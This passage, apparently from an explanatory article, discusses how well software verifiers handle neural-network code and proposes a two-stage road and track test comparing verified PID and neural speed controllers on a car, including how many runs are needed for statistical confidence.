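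Ideally, a tool would verify the code that runs on the vehicle. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of them, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. For now, engineers would do better to verify the network as if its arithmetic were exact, keep the number format and order of operations on the vehicle fixed, and add a calculated allowance for rounding.

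### Driving past the limits of the proof

A test on a real car could show whether proofs about PID controllers hold up better on the road than proofs about neural networks. Engineers would first measure the car and state ranges for its mass, engine lag, delay, tyre grip and sensor errors. They would then prove the same limit on the speed error for a PID controller and a neural controller across all of those ranges. They should also test some networks that failed verification, because the racing-car study shows that the networks that pass may not be the safer ones.

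In the first stage, they would drive within the stated ranges and record every violation of the limit. Ten runs per controller, as in the racing-car study, are too few, because a controller that violates the limit in 20% of runs still has an 11% chance of completing ten without a violation. About 300 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate under the test conditions is below 1%. Any violation would mean that the model, the stated ranges or the code was wrong, and the recordings should show which.

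In the second stage, engineers would test the controllers outside their proved ranges on a closed track. They would add ballast, software delay and false sensor readings in small steps, first one at a time and then together, until each controller broke the limit. If PID kept working much further beyond its proved range than the networks did, that would be good evidence that it copes better with unanticipated errors. If both controllers failed at about the same point, improving the vehicle model and the sensors would be more useful than replacing the network.
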